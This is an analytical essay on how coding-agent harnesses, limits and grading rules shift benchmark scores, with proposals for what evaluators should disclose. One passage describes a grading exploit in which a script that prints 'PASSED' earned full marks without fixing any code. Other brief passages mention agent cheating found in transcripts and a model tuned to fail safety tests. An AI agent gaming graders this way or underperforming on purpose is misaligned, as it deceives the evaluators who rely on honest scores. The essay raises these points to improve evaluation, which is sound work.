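Epoch AI says the harness matters most for weaker models, and several results support this. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores vary less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). In Dan and colleagues' study, only the weakest model shows large differences between harnesses. In Claw-SWE-Bench, all three models vary by 10 points or more, but the weakest, Qwen 3.6-flash, varies more than twice as much as the other two. Claude Opus 5.5, by far the strongest model in Liu and Han's study, had the same outcome in all three harnesses on 373 of 391 tasks.

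Some frontier models' scores do vary a lot between harnesses, though. Claude Opus 5's varied by 27 points on Terminal-Bench. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office workflows in several languages, reports 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1, which is no stronger, stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in four harnesses. But it varied by 10 points in Claw-SWE-Bench, so its scores are steady only with some tasks and harnesses.

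The effect of changing the harness probably depends more on the difficulty of the tasks than on the strength of the model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 95% of Liu and Han's larger set, so few tasks were close enough to its limit for the harness to decide the outcome. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was much harder for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only 2 to 6 of 63 tasks on that benchmark, too few for any harness to stand out. Inkling's results also fit this explanation. On the 51 hardest tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, it solved 21 in pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points instead of 7.5.

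Even for a strong model, a strict scoring rule can make the differences between harnesses larger. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and that score varies by 6.6 points between harnesses. The share of tasks it completes in full varies by 9.1 points, because a task doesn't count as complete if even one small part is missing.

### Tight limits

A limit can create a gap between harnesses that otherwise perform equally well. Liu and Han demonstrated this by rescoring finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set. They counted a run as failed if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens, which was the median across the three harnesses:

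| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token limit | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| At most 7,900 tokens written | 53.5% | 49.2% | 33.7% |
| Median tokens written | 6,400 | 7,300 | 9,900 |

The limit creates a gap of almost 20 points where there was none, and the ranking follows how much the model writes in each harness. An agent that knew about the limit would presumably write less, so a real test might show a smaller gap. Lewis found a similar pattern with context windows. Shortening old tool output raised scores when the window was small, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro when it was large. On FeatureBench, shortening kept some advantage even with a large window.

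Limits may also explain the largest gap in Vats and Golev's study. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved four fewer tasks than OpenCode. Goose had at most 40 turns, and eight of its failures with that model came from running out of turns. OpenCode had only a 15-minute time limit, because the researchers couldn't set a turn limit for it.

Time and turn limits can't explain the large gaps between harnesses in general. Li and colleagues allowed eight hours per task on Terminal-Bench. Yao and colleagues allowed 150 turns, but their agents made about 16 model calls on a typical task. In Claw-SWE-Bench, GenericAgent had the lowest score with Qwen 3.6-flash, even though its average run took only five minutes of the hour allowed.

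Li and colleagues' comparison is also unequal, but in a different way. They had to assemble an agent from openJiuwen's components themselves, and on two of their three benchmarks they had it receive a message reporting the remaining time before each model call. The other harnesses didn't get this message. Kimi K3 scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. openJiuwen still led by 6.9 points on the benchmark without the message, so the message can't be the only reason for its lead.

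### What the swap costs

Harnesses that score about the same can still differ a lot in price and token use. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes from using Claude Code. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in pi, while GLM-5.3's token use per solved task varied little between harnesses.

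Harnesses that cost more to run don't reliably produce better scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra passed 60.3% of tasks in the pi harness at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94. Newer versions of a harness may not be better value either. Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in the current release of Claude Code, and 34 in a year-old release that cost less than half as much to run.

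The 40-fold difference that Vats and Golev report is probably mostly an accounting error. Their numbers for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus work out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough for the instructions, let alone a conversation that the harness resends each time. Goose may have reported only part of what it sent. In Harness-Bench, Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode used 331,000, a ratio of 1.3. A similar error affected Arjmandi's first version, which put the cost of deepagents per solved task at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's harness. Arjmandi lowered the estimate to between 1.3 and 1.6 after discovering that the software had counted reused text twice.

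Even correct token counts are hard to predict from a harness's design. Of the three harnesses Liu and Han tested, mini-SWE-agent sends by far the shortest instructions. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it used the most tokens, because the model took 141 turns per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

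## Should every model run in the same harness?

An evaluator who compares models can run them all in a common harness, meaning one harness for every model, or run each in its native harness, the one that the model's own developer makes. The choice can decide which model wins. Ramp, a business-software company, tested models both ways, with a generic harness that offers only the bash shell as the common one. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, gives scores for several models, including these two:

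| Model | Native harness | Generic harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% |

Opus leads by 10.6 points in the generic harness and trails by 2.6 in the native ones. If each model keeps its better score, Opus leads by 0.8. These leads answer three different questions. Let *s*(*m*, *h*) be the pass rate of model *m* in harness *h*:

- How do models A and B compare under equal conditions? The answer is *s*(A, *h*) − *s*(B, *h*), with the same harness *h* for both.
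- What does a product deliver to its users? The answer is *s*(A, *h*) for the product's own harness, with the settings that customers get.
- What is the most a model can do with reasonable effort? The answer is the highest *s*(A, *h*) among all the harnesses that someone could reasonably build or adapt for the model.

A researcher who tracks progress in models needs to compare them under equal conditions. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex needs product scores and should keep the default settings when testing, because a run with a higher turn limit or an extra reminder doesn't measure the product it would buy. A government agency that wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into computers needs the highest score the model can reach, since criminals can pick their own harness.

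Some leaderboards mix these quantities. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 scientific tasks, runs Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Grok Build. It also runs Kimi K3 in Claude Code, although Kimi K3 has a native harness, Kimi Code. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% and Kimi K3 scored 7.1%, a gap that is probably too large for the harness to explain. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 8.6%, and its small lead over Kimi K3 could easily come from the harness or from chance.

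### The case for a common harness

The SWE-bench team wanted to compare language models from the start, but its original leaderboard accepts any system that fixes bugs. Some entries run a model in a simple loop, while others make several attempts and review them before choosing one. A high score may therefore reflect a good model or an elaborate harness around an average one. To compare models more directly, the team added a leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench website now shows this leaderboard by default for SWE-bench Verified.

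A common harness also makes results easier to reproduce. Williams and colleagues report that they used mini-SWE-agent 2.4.3 for their SWE-Serve scores, and anyone can download that version. An evaluator who uses one harness also has to connect only that one to the benchmark. Each additional harness needs its own adapter, and a poor adapter lowered OpenClaw's score by more than 50 points.

Epoch AI adds that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", in which the evaluator repeatedly tries changes and keeps those that raise the score on the same tasks used for the final measurement. The score then partly reflects how long the evaluator kept trying. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, but thinks measuring the frontier of ability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

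### What equal conditions can hide

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit organisation, uses a common harness for its public dashboard of AI progress. It runs every model in Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. To check this setup, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares its scores on the 731 public tasks with the developers' published figures, and for three OpenAI models with CAIS's own runs in Codex:

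| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

The two small OpenAI models scored 12 and 15 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, far more than chance would explain on 731 tasks. Terminus-2 also greatly widened the gap between them and the larger GPT-5.4, which led GPT-5.4 nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. CAIS reports a 25-point gap between the two harnesses for the older GPT-5.

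Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 3 points higher in Terminus-2 than Anthropic had reported. So Opus leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points on the common harness but trails by 4 in the developers' figures. Neither comparison establishes which model is better, because the two companies' test conditions may differ in other ways, and the common harness may disadvantage a model that handles a bare command line less well.

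Vals AI observes that models with high scores on its bash-only version of SWE-bench Verified tend to be proficient with the shell. Shell proficiency is useful to a programmer who works at a command line, but it is a different skill from finding and fixing bugs, and a bash-only harness measures the two together.

Epoch AI's own harness compromises by giving every model both a text editor in the style of Anthropic's and a patch tool in the style of OpenAI's, so a model can use whichever it knows. Epoch AI says it chose these designs because they come from the two leading providers of coding models and other developers often adopt them. OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1 get newer versions of OpenAI's tools, so the harness isn't quite identical for every model. That difference seems reasonable because it avoids testing a model on tools it has never used, though the harness doesn't help models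 that expect a third kind of editor.

### Do models do better in their native harnesses?

If native harnesses reliably raised scores, a common harness would understate every model, though perhaps by similar amounts. The evidence is mixed. Arjmandi found a difference of about one point in either direction, with wide uncertainty. Williams and colleagues took the two best models on SWE-Serve and ran each of the 53 tasks three times in the native harness as well as in mini-SWE-agent:

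| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Native harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

The differences amount to 3 and 9 passes out of 159 attempts. If two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's comparisons, the standard error is about 3 points. Codex's deficit could then easily be due to chance, and Claude Code's is borderline significant. Neither model is likely to score over 4 points higher in its native harness on these tasks.

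The comparison slightly favours mini-SWE-agent. Williams and colleagues had tried five settings for how much the models reason in mini-SWE-agent, but they ran the native harnesses only at the maximum, the setting that had scored best in mini-SWE-agent. The best of five scores is usually a little lucky, and another setting might have suited Claude Code better. However, Claude Opus 5 scored 74% at the high setting and 75% at the maximum in mini-SWE-agent, so the choice of setting probably explains only a small part of the 6-point gap.

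Ramp's figures look quite different. Besides GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 also lost a lot in the generic harness, falling from 52.4% to 42.6% and from 64.4% to 55.4%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the test, lost only 0.4 points. All the scores that micjm lists are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 attempts per score. If so, chance is very unlikely to explain losses of 9 or 10 points. This is a company's own test, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but CAIS found losses of a similar size with OpenAI's smaller models.

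micjm plotted the change in score against a general index of model ability for 13 models and found that stronger models tended to lose less. The trend has a p-value of 0.051, and ability accounts for about 30% of the variation in score change. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder score almost the same on the ability index (42 and 41), yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a generic harness is fair to a model just because the model is strong.

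Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OS-BENCH*, tested six models in three harnesses on 91 tasks. In each task, part of a program's support for Linux is missing, and the agent has to restore it without breaking the program on Windows. Each agent had up to 100 turns and five hours. The table gives the number of tasks passed on both systems, with the number passed on Linux alone in brackets:

| Model | SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenHands |
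|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 (43) | 22 (50) | 19 (43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 (40) | 19 (42) | 18 (45) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 (20) | 16 (38) | 15 (42) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 (49) | 18 (39) | 24 (50) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 (22) | 15 (41) | 21 (44) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 (36) | 17 (32) | 16 (35) |

(Claude Sonnet 5 gets credit for a task if either of two runs solved it, so its row isn't comparable with the others.)

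Jin and colleagues found, and stress, that no harness was best for every model, but chance alone would almost certainly produce the same result. If the three harnesses were equally good, one of them would come first for all six models less than 1% of the time. Without Claude Sonnet 5, the harnesses passed 88, 92 and 92 tasks in total.

The Linux results are better evidence that a harness can be wrong for a particular model. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 20 tasks in SWE-agent and 42 in OpenHands, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01) even if the two runs had solved no tasks in common. An evaluator who used SWE-agent as the common harness would report that Luna solved half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Terra, but with OpenHands the gap would be only three tasks.

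In this comparison, Claude Code was the worst harness for Claude Opus 4.8, even though it is that model's native harness, while the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol did best there. Since a model's native harness may not be its best, an evaluator who wants the highest attainable score has to try others too.

### How hard should an evaluator try?

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving its prompts and tools or by training it further. In guidelines from March 2024, METR explains why safety tests need it. If someone steals a model, or its developer releases it openly, other people can modify it. Users of a widely available model will also try many prompts and tools, and some may find better ones than the evaluator did. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test. This is harder to get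 away with if the evaluator tries to make the model succeed.

Suppose a safety policy required extra precautions for any model that passes 45% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex, so the choice of harness would determine whether the precautions applied. An error of that size puts one model in the wrong place in a ranking, but in a safety test it could lead a company to release a model without the protections that its own policy requires.

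METR's guidelines distinguish failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on nearly any task. The harness may cut off the instructions by mistake, or the agent may wait for approval from a person who isn't there.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

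The evaluator improves the harness and model on a set of practice tasks, then runs the final test. Real failures in the final test count as failures. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success.

One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, though it has plenty of tokens left. The suggested fix is to tell the agent how many tokens remain and remind it to check carefully. But the same message could make an overcautious agent check even more. A reminder that fixes a spurious failure in one model may therefore be a tradeoff in another, so the evaluator has to test it on both.

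The guidelines err towards a high score by design, which suits a safety test but not a ranking. Counting spurious failures as successes is especially generous. For example, it would count all of GPT-5's unsubmitted runs on SWE-Bench Pro as passes, though rerunning those tasks might add far fewer. To compare models, the evaluator would have to fix the fault in the harness and rerun every model, including those that had worked despite it.

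"Reasonable effort" is also hard to define, since someone can always try one more prompt. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators continue until they have dealt with every major type of failure on the practice tasks, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, which another team can test by trying to beat the score. METR had not tried the full procedure when it published the guidelines, and it describes them as informed guesses.

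### Choosing the best harness on the test tasks

Reporting a model's best score from several harnesses usually overstates what the model can do, because the highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as a good harness.

For its *FrontierHarness Eval*, Runta ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine harnesses, with 30 attempts per configuration. Codex came first with 20 passes. Kimi Code, the native harness, had 17, and the two lowest configurations had 15 each. The average was 17.4, so an evaluator who reported only the best result would give Kimi K3 66.7% instead of the 58% average.

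Luck alone could produce that gain. If all 12 configurations were equally good, and two runs disagreed on 14% of tasks, the best one would pass about 2.4 more tasks than the average, a lead of 8 percentage points. The observed lead was 2.6 tasks. Codex may still be the best harness for Kimi K3, but these results give little reason to expect it to score 66.7% again on new tasks.

The error also distorts rankings when some models get more tries than others. The main SWE-Serve leaderboard shows each model at the reasoning level that scored highest on the test tasks. Williams and colleagues tried five levels for each of five models and one level for each of six others. Their uncertainty intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points for a typical score. If a model's five levels were equally good, its best score would be about 2.3 points too high on average, while the score of a model tested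 at one level would not be inflated this way. The actual bias is probably smaller, because more reasoning usually helps, so the highest level would often have scored best without any luck.

The remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. The evaluator tries the same number of configurations for each model, with the same amount of computing and engineering time, then freezes the best one for each. The evaluator then runs the test tasks and reports the result even if it is disappointing. The tasks used to choose the harness should preferably come from different repositories than the test tasks, since an instruction that helps with one Django bug may help with many others.

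Setting aside 100 of 500 tasks for practice raises the standard error of a comparison by only about 12%, from 1.7 to 1.9 points at the usual 14% disagreement. The standard error on the 100 practice tasks themselves is 3.7 points, which is too large to identify small improvements, but those tasks can reveal the faults most worth fixing, such as an editing tool that the model can't use or a harness that ends the run at the output cap. METR also advises evaluators to compare the model's scores on the practice tasks and the remaining tasks afterwards. If the model does much better on the practice tasks, the evaluator may have fitted the harness to them too closely.

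Even if an evaluator puts equal effort into tuning for each model, one model may still benefit more from its developer's earlier work. A company may have spent years adapting its harness to its models, or trained a model inside the harness, as happened with DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. This isn't a problem when measuring the best a model can do, because the result of that work is available to anyone who uses the model. But in a comparison under equal conditions, a native harness gives its own model an advantage that a few days of tuning for the other model may not match.

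### When the common harness changes

A common harness has to stay the same for old and new scores to be comparable, but it may become a bad fit for new models. Epoch AI faced this problem with SWE-bench Verified. Its February 2026 overhaul, which it labelled version 2.0.0, raised the scores of the models it retested.

Suppose an old model scores 60% in the old harness and would score 66% in the new one, while a new model scores 70% in the new harness. A graph that mixed results from the two harnesses would show 10 points of progress, but 6 of those would come from the change of harness. Epoch AI's default graph avoids this by leaving out all results from before version 2.0.0. This also removes any older model that Epoch AI didn't retest, so the graph shows a shorter record of progress.

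Retesting some models under the new version of the harness shows how far their scores moved, but an evaluator can't safely add the average change to the other models' scores. CAIS's results show that harness changes affect models very differently, and a model that never hit the old token limits would gain nothing from higher ones. If a provider has withdrawn an old model, nobody can rerun it to measure the change.

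The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI also added Claude Code and Codex as alternatives to its own harness, along with a tool that lets agents check how many tokens they have used. Its results can therefore include scores from a common harness and scores from finished products. Epoch AI raised the version number again for this change and for a software update on the same day, although it expected neither to affect existing scores.

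## What should evaluators report and control?

Epoch AI numbers the versions of its harness, so readers can avoid comparing scores from different versions. McFadyen and colleagues found that many scores are published without reporting even a turn or time limit. As a result, readers often can't tell whether an agent with a low score wrote wrong code or ran out of turns.

### What existing proposals require

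*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Every benchmark submission would include a "Harness Card" that covers execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, checks and permissions. Its fields include the maximum number of turns, the time limits for the task and for each turn, network access, the retry policy and the stopping rule.

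They accept either a comparison of models in one disclosed common harness or a grid that runs several models in several harnesses and reports how the scores vary. They don't ask everyone to use the same harness. The smallest valid grid has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, stopping rules and grader throughout.

Their experiment suggests that the card needs more fields. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, with a limit of 50 turns. The plainest harness kept the whole conversation and never retried a failed tool call. The most elaborate one shortened old output, had the model check its work at every step, and could return to an earlier state when the agent got stuck in a loop. The models scored 8.5 to 13.0 points higher in the most elaborate harness than in the plainest.

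Zhang and colleagues report that agents in the plainest harness often reached a plausible fix and still failed, sometimes because they ran out of turns. Part of the gain may therefore depend on how the harness handled unfinished work at turn 50, but neither their example card nor their longer specification includes that rule. The card also has no fields for the prompt text or the output cap, which was only 4,096 tokens in this experiment. Without the prompt text, readers could miss a countdown reminder.

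Evaluators who compare the variance between harnesses with the variance between models should also publish the score of every model-harness combination, because the result depends heavily on which models and harnesses they pick. Zhang and colleagues found that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and concluded that the harness often matters more than the model. But they had picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built three harnesses to be different. Dan and colleagues, who used finished harnesses and less evenly matched models, found the reverse.

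*Position* proposes a shorter list of details: the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment (a short code that changes if any file changes). It also calls for at least one experiment that varies something other than the model. Changing the turn limit would qualify.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is mainly for people who build benchmarks. It covers whether a task requires the intended skill, whether the grader detects success, and what the builders report. These checks can catch serious errors, such as one in tau-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% because the right outcome of an impossible request was an unchanged database. The reporting items include open data and code, statistical significance and comparisons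 with baselines. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met all the reporting items. However, the checklist has no item on turn limits, reminders or stopping rules.

There is still little government guidance for coding agents. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft treats the harness as an evaluation setting and covers stopping conditions and token, time and cost budgets. This makes the draft more relevant to turn limits than the checklist is.

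The NIST AI 800-2 draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. But Princeton University researchers who run each task five times ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), issued in July, does not cover agent evaluations. It refers readers to the NIST draft, the checklist and METR's protocol instead. Britain belongs to the network, and four of the checklist's authors were from the UK's AI Security Institute. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the agency's latest draft, which is on a different subject, how much AI adds to what people can do.

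### The protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues describe their runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in enough detail for others to repeat most of the setup. They used Claude Code 2.1.278, Codex 0.155.1 and mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, and also give the version of the software that managed the containers. They set no turn or cost limit in mini-SWE-agent. Each task had a budget of 3,000 seconds, but the agent had to stop after 2,940, and its patch at that point went to the grader.

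The grader applied the patch to a fresh container and ran the tests there. The original benchmark had run them in the container the agent had used, which made cheating possible. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and it received full marks without changing any source code. They now grade each patch in both the agent's container and a fresh one. If the results differ, they grade it twice more in fresh containers and take the majority of the three clean results. They also confirmed that the reference solution passes all 642 tasks and that an empty patch fails all of them.

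Dan and colleagues don't specify whether the agents knew about the deadline, which could affect how they used their time. They also used different rules when they compared mini-SWE-agent, pi and OpenCode. They graded patches only in the agent's own container. If an attempt failed after reaching the time limit or because of a technical fault, they reran it once and counted the second result.

A second try of this kind can only raise a score, and it helps slow agents most. Dan and colleagues applied the rule to all nine combinations, but that doesn't make its effect equal. The three models have the same mini-SWE-agent scores in this comparison as on the main leaderboard, so the leaderboard may include second attempts too. It should be possible to check this in the detailed results that Dan and colleagues released.

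### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to measure a harness change, or make a model's score understandable, could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the harness version and publish every prompt. This includes messages that appear only in some runs, such as countdown reminders, continuation prompts and error messages. Record the model's exact version and reasoning level as well.
2. List every limit and what happens when a run reaches it. Readers need to know the number, whether the agent knows it, and whether the harness discards the work, grades it or lets the agent continue.
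3. Count the runs by how they ended, and give the number of passes in each group. Save the patch from every run that reaches a limit, so that others can score it under either rule.
4. Read the transcripts of runs that ended without a submission, or a random sample if there are too many. Some will contain harness faults, such as a cut-off response. NIST recommends reading transcripts to find cheating, with AI tools to help, so the evaluator should read some successful runs too.
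5. Rerun the baseline with nothing changed. This shows how far the score moves by itself.
6. Vary the turn limit and the reminder on a random subset of tasks, not just on failed ones. With two limits, each with and without the reminder, there are four combinations, and the main run already supplies one of them.
7. Report differences task by task, with intervals and costs. Dan and colleagues do this for the harnesses they compared. Kimi K3 solved six tasks only in pi and 17 only in OpenCode, a difference of 1.7 points with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.2.

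The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, if many runs end at the output cap, an evaluator should address that before paying to test turn limits. The International Network advises evaluators to document each change they make to their setup along the way, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### A model disclosure

Suppose a company announces that a new search tool in version 2.1 of its harness has raised the pass rate by 3 points. All the numbers in this disclosure are invented:

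| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tasks | Model M, high reasoning, 500 tasks | same |
| Tools | shell, editor, text search | same, plus new search tool |
| Prompts | published in full, no reminders | same, plus description of new tool |
| Limits | 100 turns, 120 seconds per command, 32,000 tokens per response | same |
| Agent knows the turn limit | no | no |
| Response reaches the output cap | continuation prompt | same |
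| Unfinished work at the turn limit | discarded, but saved | graded |
| Network and grading | no internet, fresh container | same |
| Total passes | 340 (68.0%) | 355 (71.0%) |
| Submitted | 452 runs, 340 passed | 455 runs, 343 passed |
| Turn limit, with changes | 37 runs, 0 passed | 34 runs, 12 passed |
| Turn limit, no changes | 9 runs, 0 passed | 8 runs, 0 passed |
| Technical fault | 2 runs, 0 passed | 3 runs, 0 passed |
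| Unchanged rerun | 345 passes (69.0%) | none |
| Tasks solved by this version only | 30 | 45 |
| Difference, with 95% interval | | +3.0 points (−0.4 to 6.4) |
| 100 tasks, limit of 100 turns | none | 70 passes, 73 with reminder |
| 100 tasks, limit of 200 turns | none | 74 passes, 73 with reminder |
| Average cost per task | $1.10 | $1.32 |

The company also publishes the result of each task, including whether the run reached the turn limit.

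The 3-point gain could be due to chance, since the interval includes zero and an unchanged rerun of version 2.0 gained a point. The more serious problem is that version 2.1 changed two things at once. It has a new search tool, and its harness grades unfinished work that version 2.0 would have discarded.

Twelve of the passes in version 2.1 come from runs that reached the turn limit. Without them, version 2.1 has 343 passes and version 2.0 has 340, a lead of 0.6 points. Suppose the task-by-task results show that version 2.0 failed nine of those 12 tasks and passed the other three. Under the old rule, 36 tasks would then pass only in version 2.1 and 33 only in version 2.0, and the interval for the lead would run from −2.7 to 3.9 points. The disclosure therefore provides hardly any evidence that the search tool raised the pass rate.

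A reader could also ask the company to apply the new rule to the old version. The company saved the 37 unfinished patches from version 2.0, so it can grade them without calling the model again. If they passed as often as the unfinished patches from version 2.1, about 13 would pass. Version 2.0 would then have 353 passes, only two fewer than version 2.1.

The test on 100 tasks is too small to detect modest effects. Assuming the same rate of disagreement between runs, the standard error of each difference is almost 4 points, so none of these results shows that a higher turn limit or a reminder helps. Counting how runs ended gives a firmer bound on the gain from raising the limit. In version 2.1, 42 runs reached the limit and 30 of them failed, so letting those runs continue could add at most 6 points.

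The cost per task rises by 20%, and the cost per solved task rises from $1.62 to $1.86. A customer would need better evidence of a benefit before paying the extra. If the true gain were 3 points, the company would need about four runs of each version to detect it reliably, assuming scores vary between reruns about as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found.

### What current leaderboards disclose

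The SWE-Bench Pro V2 leaderboard lists the harness and reasoning level beside each model, while SWE-Serve, the benchmark by Williams and colleagues, reports different details. *Position* reproduces nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness.

| | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | SWE-Serve | Terminal-Bench entries |
|---|---|---|---|
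| Harness | name and version | name and version | name only |
| Limits | 50 minutes | 350 turns, 210 minutes | not in the entries |
| Unfinished work | graded | graded | not in the entries |
| Runs that reached a limit | count for one model | failures, all models together | not in the entries |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 3 | not in the entries |
| Uncertainty | yes | yes | for eight of nine |

The Terminal-Bench maintainers publish the time limits separately and require entrants to follow them, but a reader who sees only the entries can't tell how much of the 22-point gap comes from better tools and how much from a harness that handles the end of a run differently. Reporting how many runs ended in each way would at least narrow down the explanations.

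SWE-Bench Pro V2 and SWE-Serve report much more, but neither gives complete numbers. Publishing SWE-Serve's count of failures at the turn limit for each model would cost nothing extra and would let readers judge each score separately.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST warns beneath the results that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget. The warning is useful, but it doesn't give the size of the effect. CAIS describes its common setup in an appendix and also publishes Codex scores for three models, which are much more informative than a general warning.

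### Cost, closed harnesses and tuning to the test

Evaluators already have most of the information they would need for full disclosure. The prompts and limits are set in the harness, and its logs normally record why each run ended. The main expense is reruns. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on their Claude Code runs, or about $1,900 for all 642 tasks. At that rate, the five runs that the Princeton researchers recommend would cost about $9,300 per model, and testing three additional combinations of turn limit and reminder on 100 tasks would cost about $870.

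Smaller experiments can be much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues report a total cost of $216 for their nine combinations of model and harness. An evaluator with little money should probably rerun the baseline first and skip the other experiments. Shared software also saves work. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that existing tasks and tools let builders spend their effort on expertise and validation.

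Native harnesses pose a harder problem because some are closed and many change every few days. Dan and colleagues could still fix the versions of Claude Code and Codex, and Liu and Han ran a year-old release of Claude Code. An evaluator who can't see a harness's source code can often record the requests it sends to the model, which contain the instructions, tool descriptions and reminders. If the developer doesn't allow these to be published, the evaluator could publish a hash of the fixed instructions so that others can check whether they have changed.

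Fixing the harness version doesn't stop the model or the provider's servers from changing, however. An evaluator comparing two releases should therefore run both in the same period, with their tasks mixed together, so that a change on the provider's side affects both about equally. Reusing last month's score for the old release would save money, but the provider may have changed something since then.

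Published rules can also help developers tune a harness to a benchmark. If a benchmark discards unfinished work after 100 turns, a developer can instruct the agent to submit at turn 95. Keeping the limit secret does little to prevent this, because anyone who can run the benchmark can discover it. Grading whatever work exists at the limit is more effective, because it removes most of the benefit of that instruction.

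The tasks and their solutions need more protection than the settings. Zhu and colleagues ask for both open data and measures against contamination, but these aims conflict if a model can train on the published tasks. Published transcripts create the same risk because a successful run contains a working solution. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to release transcripts so that others can check how agents behaved. A reasonable compromise would be to publish transcripts for the public tasks and let an outside auditor read those from a private set.

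Even with complete disclosure, a company can try ten harnesses and publish the one that favours its model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. The company would also have to report how many harnesses it tried and test the chosen one on fresh tasks.
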